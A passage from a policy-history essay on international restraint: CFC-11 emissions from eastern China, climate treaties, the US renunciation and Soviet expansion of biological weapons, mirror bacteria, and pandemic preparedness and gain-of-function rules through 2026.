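According to official reports, all countries had stopped making CFCs by the start of 2010. Old insulating foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking them for decades, but emissions should have fallen steadily. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11 had risen instead.

Two networks of instruments at 13 remote sites measure how much CFC-11 the atmosphere contains. Scientists know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can calculate how much new gas must be entering. To find the source, they used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which polluted air from China sometimes reaches. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, combined these measurements with models of the winds to trace the gas back. NOAA (2021), the American agency for the oceans and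 atmosphere, gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about half of the rise, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other usually a by-product of making it, rose and fell there at about the same time. This suggests that somebody was making new CFC-11, not just releasing old CFC-11 by demolishing buildings. Manufacturers seem to have used it in insulating foam.

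Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on the producers after the announcement. Eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the subsequent global decline, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified the remaining sources, because the monitoring network does not cover large parts of the world. The illegal production also left up to several hundred thousand tonnes of CFC-11 in new foam, which will leak out slowly.

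The episode was a fairly easy test of compliance. Nothing suggests that China's leaders wanted the CFC-11, so they lost little by enforcing the ban. Even so, emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists published evidence of the increase. Scientists detected the violation without entering any factories, but they could trace it only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind.

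### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The EPA has estimated that the protocol will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Scientists assess it every four years, and the full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026* is due at the end of the year. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

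A single year shows little about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. In its November report, NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds around the Antarctic. The hole would have been 2.5 to 5 million square kilometres larger if there had been as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

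The treaty's members exempted CFCs and similar substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions from these uses are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. In Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

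### The same method applied to climate change

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and by one American estimate the Montreal Protocol will prevent 0.5 to 1°C of warming by 2100. Governments tried to deal with the other greenhouse gases, above all carbon dioxide, in much the same way. In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended a formal international body to assess climate science, like the ozone panels, and governments created one the following year. In 1992 they signed a general convention on climate change, as they had on ozone in Vienna, and in Kyoto in 1997 they added a protocol with emission limits.

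Kyoto was expected to cost the United States far more than the Montreal Protocol. Only a few companies made CFCs, mostly for uses where substitutes would work, while most of the world's energy came from fossil fuels. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that complying with Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion, some 15 times the EPA's estimate for the Montreal Protocol, and bring it benefits of only about $12 billion. Other economists thought that such studies greatly underestimated the damage from warming. Sunstein argues only that American leaders of both parties saw Kyoto as a bad deal, and does not endorse any of the figures.

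In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy or limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period. The Montreal Protocol had set limits for developing countries too, after a delay, but the Kyoto Protocol set none for China or India. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited the Senate's 1997 vote as proof of a consensus against Kyoto, although the senators had voted before the protocol existed.

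Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point to another of Sunstein's observations, that Britain resisted limits on CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Differences in national costs explain this better than differences in trust in scientists, because a government that trusted scientists more should have been more willing to act both times. Daniel Magraw objects, in a response published with a later version of Sunstein's article, that the comparison plays down how much the two problems differ, and that governments may act on climate for reasons other than costs and benefits.

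The United States and China made pledges together in November 2014. President Barack Obama said that the United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and President Xi Jinping said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. This partly answered the Senate's old complaint that China had promised nothing. It was a step towards conditional restraint, but neither pledge was legally binding or formally depended on the other. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended national pledges to nearly every country, but it lets each set its own target and has no trade penalties for countries that miss theirs or stay out.

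The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and left again on 27 January 2026, in Trump's second term. That month Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from the 1992 convention. Costs alone cannot explain these reversals, because a country's costs and benefits do not change that much every four years. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a response to an early version of Sunstein's argument, had already objected that national totals poorly predict what American politicians will do. China, now the largest emitter, has remained in the agreement.

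## Biological weapons: American renunciation and Soviet expansion

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had secret programmes to develop biological weapons, which spread disease with bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons made by living things). American scientists warned that these weapons endangered everyone, including the country that perfected them. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in April 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Unlike the ozone treaty, it required the superpowers to give up weapons, but the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

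### The scientists' case

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, did the most of any scientist to press the case. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he says he came to the subject "purely by accident", through a friend, the chemist Paul Doty, who advised the government's new arms control agency. Meselson worked at the agency in the summer of 1963 and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's germ laboratory in Maryland. He has often recounted that when he asked an officer there why the United States wanted anthrax weapons, the officer answered that they would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. On the way back, Meselson realised that a country rich enough to afford nuclear weapons had the most to lose if mass killing became cheap.

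A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states could make, while germ weapons require little more than the kind of equipment that produces vaccines. If the United States proved that germ weapons worked, poorer countries could copy them and threaten it with a "poor man's atomic bomb".

The United States had little use for biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and sunlight or a change of wind can ruin an attack. If an enemy used germs first, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

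Critics of the programme also warned that an attack might get out of control, but this was their weakest argument. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global plague. Germ weapons were a poor choice for a nuclear power, even though secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale.

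### How the case reached Nixon

In 1967 Meselson and his colleagues sent President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists, but it did not change policy. Their access improved in January 1969, when Nixon made Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson and Doty from Harvard, his national security adviser. A list of letters in the Meselson CBW Archive shows Kissinger thanking Meselson that June for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal microbe. In September Meselson wrote a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified. A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended ending the offensive germ programme.

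Meselson's personal influence is easy to exaggerate. When the *New York Times* called him a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger's, Meselson (1969) wrote, evidently to Kissinger, that he would be glad if it were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived.

The scientists did not start the official review either. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for it, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped together two separate programmes. He may have hoped to protect the chemical one. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and the National Security Council did not discuss the results until 18 November.

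A week later Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also promised never to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, and to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

The announcement left it unclear whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons, and officials disagreed. On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970), arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by grouping toxins with biological weapons. On 14 February Nixon renounced toxins too.

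### Why Nixon agreed

The warning came first and reached the White House, and Nixon's statement repeated part of it. He said biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The statement is only modest evidence of his motives, because he chose the most dramatic argument available, which was also the least sound.

Nixon was blunter in private. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The most common rival explanation for Nixon's decision is that biological weapons had little military value, but the scientists had been making that point for years, so both explanations can be true. Pentagon planners could have reached the same conclusion without Meselson's help, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted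 to keep an offensive programme.

Nixon had political reasons to act in 1969. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the Vietnam War in Washington ten days before the announcement. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism around the world. In March 1968, nerve gas from an Army test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep. According to a chronology by CBW Events, Congressman Richard McCarthy asked whether the country would answer a germ attack in kind, and whether it made sense to rely on weapons nobody had experience using. At the United Nations, where Moscow had proposed a ban on chemical and biological weapons, the American ambassador complained that his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled policy.

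These pressures explain why Nixon wanted to announce something, but not why he chose to renounce germ weapons. The sheep had died from a chemical weapon, and the protesters objected to tear gas and herbicides, which Nixon kept. The scientists' arguments fit his choice much better. Without them, the review might still have led to a smaller programme, but probably one that kept toxins and some offensive research.

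If the scientists were right, Nixon's decision belongs at step 3 on the scale, because the United States gave up very little and discouraged other countries from acquiring a cheap way to threaten it. The decision looks like step 5 because Nixon did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. It was also a rare case in which leaders learned from a warning that they could safely ignore what their rival was doing.

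### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone because talks on banning them together with chemical weapons had stalled. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. The two superpowers then agreed on the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring such weapons but allows work on germs for peaceful or protective purposes.

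The convention has no verification system. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the superpowers removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Other historians say that the draft never contained on-site verification, although it did provide for the United Nations to investigate complaints that someone had used germ weapons.

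The chance of catching a violator in time was therefore close to zero, far below what the two navies needed for their agreement to hold. American officials could accept this because they had already decided to give up the weapons, so the treaty required almost nothing more of the United States and left the Soviet Union free to cheat.

### The Soviet Union goes the other way

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
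|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| February 1970 | Nixon renounces toxins | |
| 1971 | Begins destroying its stocks | Accepts a separate treaty; at the end of the year, approves a massive expansion of its programme |
| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |
| April 1974 | | Sets up Biopreparat |
| March 1975 | The convention enters into force | The convention enters into force; the weapons programme continues |

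Biopreparat was officially a civilian agency that made medicines, but according to *Biohazard*, the memoir of its former first deputy chief, Alibek, its real work was to develop germ weapons. By Leitenberg's count, the whole Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have begun making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. Some of the research was entirely new. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a project called Hunter, which tried to combine bacteria and viruses so that antibiotics that killed the bacteria would release the viruses.

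Scientists helped bring about the Soviet expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reportedly convinced the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed biological weapons based on the new methods of genetics. Leitenberg names a small group of senior Academy scientists among the main forces behind the programme, along with the military and defence industry officials. The scientists also had a professional interest in the programme, because Soviet genetics had barely recovered from decades of political persecution and military money could pay for modern laboratories.

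Meselson and Ovchinnikov were experts in closely related fields, and each found a way to reach his country's leader. Meselson used his expertise to argue for giving up germ weapons, Ovchinnikov used his to argue for improving them, and both governments took the advice. Scientific standing and access to leaders therefore make restraint more likely only if the scientists who have them want restraint.

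The American argument should have applied to the Soviet Union, which also had thousands of nuclear weapons. It may have failed to persuade Moscow partly because many people in the Soviet programme thought the American renunciation was a trick. Alibek believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a programme.

American agencies had encouraged Soviet suspicion. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

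Some historians think the deception mattered, because the Soviet Union stepped up its work soon afterwards. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that it did not affect the decision. He found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he has seen, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what leaders believed in 1971. The memoirs do not settle the matter either, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the top decisions were made, according to the National Defense University.

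Meselson was right to fear that others would copy American weapons, although the most important imitator was a superpower, the Soviet Union. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. The Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets. Soviet scientists had also learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme who later campaigned against germ warfare.

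On the five-step scale, the Soviet signature counts only as a statement. The cheating did little to weaken the United States, because Soviet delivery systems could not reach any US territory except Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were in Europe and China, so American allies faced more of the risk than Americans did.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The United States blamed an accident at a Soviet weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, Meselson was inclined to believe the Soviet explanation. He had some reason to doubt his own government. In 1981 it accused communist forces in Asia of using toxins called "yellow rain", a charge most scientists came to reject.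 In 1988 the Soviet physician Pyotr Burgasov brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States, and many more Western scientists accepted the meat explanation.

Meselson was able to take a team to the city in 1992. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Bad meat would not have killed people in a straight line downwind. The team's 1994 article in *Science* reported at least 66 deaths.

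Meselson thus disproved a story he had helped make credible. His mistake had helped hide the Soviet programme, and it shows that a scientist who is right about a weapon can still misjudge the rival building it.

Western governments got firm evidence of the Soviet programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Although he had let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, he did not give similar access to the germ laboratories. He was struggling to hold the Soviet Union together, and his military lied to him about the details.

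Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He also said that the military had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin promised to end the programme but left the officers who ran it in their jobs. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but talks on the details collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

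### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise many of their targets by molecular shape, so both might fail to stop it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

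Some of the signatories had previously tried to create mirror organisms, so it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the work. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them write that calling for a ban is "not something that we do often or lightly". The warning also came early, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years.

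Governments have less reason to want mirror bacteria than they had to want nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and could be useful in medicines, so a UK government note (2025) recommends treating research on them separately from research on mirror organisms. The note summarises experts' views and is not official policy.

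On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among them. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy mainly grew out of the dispute over risky virus research, so the 2024 warning probably explains only the mention of mirror organisms. That mention is a modest example of step 3. According to another footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would require further legislation. As of September, no government had banned mirror life research by law, according to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense yet.

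Americans and Chinese outside government have reached some agreement. In February the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States work with China and commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. They also warn against secrecy and against statements that could create mistrust. The false messages of 1969 to 1971 are a good example of what they warn against.

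The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit mirror bacteria as weapons, but it does not stop a laboratory from creating them for peaceful research. The treaty had 189 members by December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It still has no verification system, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, but its February 2026 session produced only a procedural report, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). The group met again in August.

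## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

While the Soviet Union was building up its germ weapons programme, it was helping the United States and other countries wipe out smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. Progress was slow until 1967, when the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson took charge of a larger effort. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive tropical heat, and the United States provided money and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

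Smallpox was already infecting at least 10 million people a year in 1967, so nobody had to forecast it. Doctors had a vaccine dating from 1796, and officials could watch the number of cases fall. The eradication campaign also paid for itself. The United States was spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out, half of what the whole campaign cost between 1967 and 1979. The campaign was step 3 on the scale for both superpowers. By contrast, a government that prepares for a future pandemic spends money now on protection against a disease that may not exist yet, and if no pandemic comes, voters see no benefit from the spending.

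### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Early in 1976 an influenza virus from pigs infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. In March David Sencer, director of the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo recommending vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford consulted a panel of scientists and announced the plan eleven days after the memo. Congress soon provided $135 million for it.

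The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine that autumn, but in December officials stopped the campaign because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

The next administration asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, but that nobody had asked them for a number. At those odds it was reasonable to buy vaccine. The 1918 pandemic killed about 0.65 percent of Americans, which in 1976 would have been 1.4 million people, so even a 2 percent chance of a repeat meant 28,000 expected deaths. Medicine had improved since 1918, but the purchase would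 have been justified even if that figure were many times too high. The government's mistake was deciding in March to vaccinate everyone, when it could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

Sencer lost his job early in 1977. The wider damage to scientists' credibility is hard to measure, but later officials knew that acting on a warning could end a career. In 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic. It was milder than many people had feared, and European parliamentarians accused the WHO of causing unjustified alarm.

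### SARS and the regulations of 2005

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, and hid many cases in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed the cover-up in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before quarantines stopped it that summer.

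Governments treated the 2003 SARS outbreak as a warning and finished a revision of the International Health Regulations that they had been discussing since 1995. The old regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new ones, adopted in May 2005, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports.

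The regulations have no penalties, and a government that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and travel as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one outbreak in ten becomes an epidemic, and that early reporting costs a country 20 units every time. If there is an epidemic, early reporting saves the country 100 units and the rest of the world 1,000. On average, the country loses 20 units and gains 10, while the rest of the world gains 100. Its leaders then have a reason to wait, even though the world would be much better off if they reported early.

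After SARS, China built an online system so that hospitals could report unusual cases directly to Beijing. Progress elsewhere was slow. By the 2012 deadline, only about a fifth of the countries bound by the International Health Regulations said they had the laboratories and surveillance the rules required.

### Bush's influenza plan

President George W. Bush read John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic in the summer of 2005. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, later recalled that he came back from his ranch and told her the country needed a national strategy. The book was probably not the only reason, since a dangerous bird flu, H5N1, was spreading in Asia, and in August Hurricane Katrina had exposed how badly the government could handle a disaster. In November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and $2.3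 billion more in 2006.

Some of this investment lasted. It helped manufacturers learn to grow influenza vaccine in cells instead of eggs, and a 2006 law created an agency, BARDA, that later financed COVID-19 vaccines. The supplies did not last as well. During the 2009 pandemic the national stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, and the government never replaced most of them. By March 2020 the stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require. In 2010 the government hired a small company to design a cheap ventilator for the stockpile. A larger manufacturer bought the company in 2012, and the contract ended two years later with no ventilators delivered. Federal preparedness grants to state health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, not adjusted for inflation.

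### The warnings of 2019

Three warnings came out in the months before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up the year before, published *A World at Risk*. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The board had unusually good access to the great powers because its members included Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, George Gao, head of China's disease control centre, and Veronika Skvortsova, Russia's health minister.

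The second warning stayed inside the American government. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, from January to August 2019, officials from 19 federal agencies and 12 states rehearsed their response to an influenza virus that tourists had brought back from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died, a toll that recorded American deaths from COVID-19 passed in May 2021. A draft report in October 2019 described confusion over which agency was in charge, a shortage of money, and states that could not get masks and ventilators.

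The third was the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October. They gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2, and they concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States scored highest. The table compares some of the scores with recorded COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020.

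| | Rank | Score | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | about 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | about 1,100 |
| Thailand | 6 | 73.2 | about 1 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | about 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | less than 1 |
| China | 51 | 48.2 | about 3 |

This is a poor result for the index, although countries counted deaths differently and China's figure is doubtful. China also suffered a much larger wave after it lifted its restrictions in December 2022.

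The index's developers replied in April 2020 that they had measured what countries had available, not whether leaders would use it well. They also pointed out that the United States had ranked 175th for access to health care and scored badly on public confidence in government. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the overall score left out much of what mattered most in 2020. A 2023 study involving one of the index's sponsors adjusted for age and unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

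### Why preparation did not last

Hardly anyone in Washington disputed that a pandemic would come. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies told the Senate that the country remained vulnerable to one. But a warning that a pandemic will come eventually is equally true every year, so a leader can always put off acting for another year.

The costs and benefits also fall at different times. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year and would cost a country $2 trillion, and that spending $10 billion a year on preparation would halve the damage. The spending would save $20 billion a year on average, twice what it costs. But a president who serves four years has a 92 percent chance of spending $40 billion and seeing no pandemic. Voters seem unlikely to reward this. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters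 rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation.

Preparation also has to continue. A ban on CFCs stays in force unless somebody repeals it, but masks expire, trained staff leave, and Congress has to approve the money again each year. Bird flu and Katrina created the political support that passed Bush's plan, but that support had faded by the time the stockpile needed refilling. White House staffing has followed the same cycle. President Obama created an office for global health security after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and in 2018 President Trump's national security adviser merged it into another. Congress created a new pandemic office in 2022, but it had almost no staff by 2025. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was again calling for the White House to restore its capacity.

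Crimson Contagion avoided vagueness by identifying particular shortages. But its draft report came about three months before COVID-19 reached the United States, too late to rebuild the stockpile.

### Washington and Beijing after the outbreak

Both governments knew more in the first weeks than they told the public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, privately warns colleagues about cases that look like SARS |
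| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand Li, and China's health commission forbids laboratories to publish on the virus without permission |
| 11 January | A team in Shanghai publishes the virus's genome without permission |
| 14 January | China's health minister privately tells provincial officials that this is the most serious challenge since SARS |
| 20 January | Chinese officials publicly confirm that the virus spreads between people |
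| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 31 January | The United States bars most foreigners who have recently been in China |
| 7 February | Trump tells the journalist Bob Woodward in private that the virus is deadlier than severe flu |
| 13 March | Trump declares a national emergency |

China's reporting system failed because local officials in Wuhan held back case reports that were supposed to go to Beijing. The delay greatly increased the number of cases. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its restrictions one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier.

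For most of February, US officials could not tell how far the virus had spread because the CDC's test did not work properly. The United States also had fewer people in China who might have given early warning. The CDC's staff in Beijing had shrunk from about 47 to 14 under Trump, and an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control centre had left in July 2019.

In January Trump praised China's transparency. By March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was suggesting that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The G7 could not agree on a joint statement because the United States wanted the statement to use the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to pass a resolution on the pandemic, partly because Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether to mention the WHO.

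The United States and China also developed vaccines separately. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent more than $10 billion and helped produce vaccines that were about 95 percent effective in trials. China relied on older methods. One of its two main vaccines was about 50 percent effective in a Brazilian trial, and China never approved the American and German vaccines for general use. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly run a social media campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese vaccines when Filipinos could get few others.

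Neither country gained a military advantage from the virus, so their dispute differed from the rivalry between the two navies. Each government wanted to avoid blame, and accusing the other was an easy way to do it. During the smallpox campaign, by contrast, nobody could reasonably blame either superpower for a disease thousands of years old.

### American limits on risky virus research

The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the necessary data. The dispute over the virus's origin drew attention to an older warning about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how it could evolve.

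In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics said an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, and a group of scientists called for tighter limits. That October the Obama administration stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions. The pause followed both the scientists' warning and the accidents, which made the warning much harder to dismiss.

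The government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also suspended federal funding for dangerous work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) criticized the earlier rules for relying on self-reporting. Officials had 120 days to write new rules. They missed that deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and finished in July 2026, more than ten months late.

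Under the new policy, which also covers mirror organisms, the United States Government refuses to fund research that could cause serious harm by producing any of seven outcomes. These include recreating an extinct pathogen or making a pathogen that spreads more easily, evades vaccines or infects new species. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent board must review the project first. The process still begins with researchers stating in writing whether their work is dangerous, but the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it is not.

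Microbiologists object that the categories are too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The projects that officials suspended in 2025 give the objection some weight. The report on Huxiu counts 40, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the new reviews are in place.

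These limits are step 3 on the scale. The United States reduces its own risk of an accident whatever other countries do, though it may also lose some useful knowledge. The policy bars American funding for laboratories in "countries of concern" and encourages all countries to stop such experiments, but it does not restrict research that China funds itself. It mostly exempts purely computational research.

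### The Pandemic Agreement

After more than three years of negotiations, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11, including Russia, abstained. China supported it. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, took no part.

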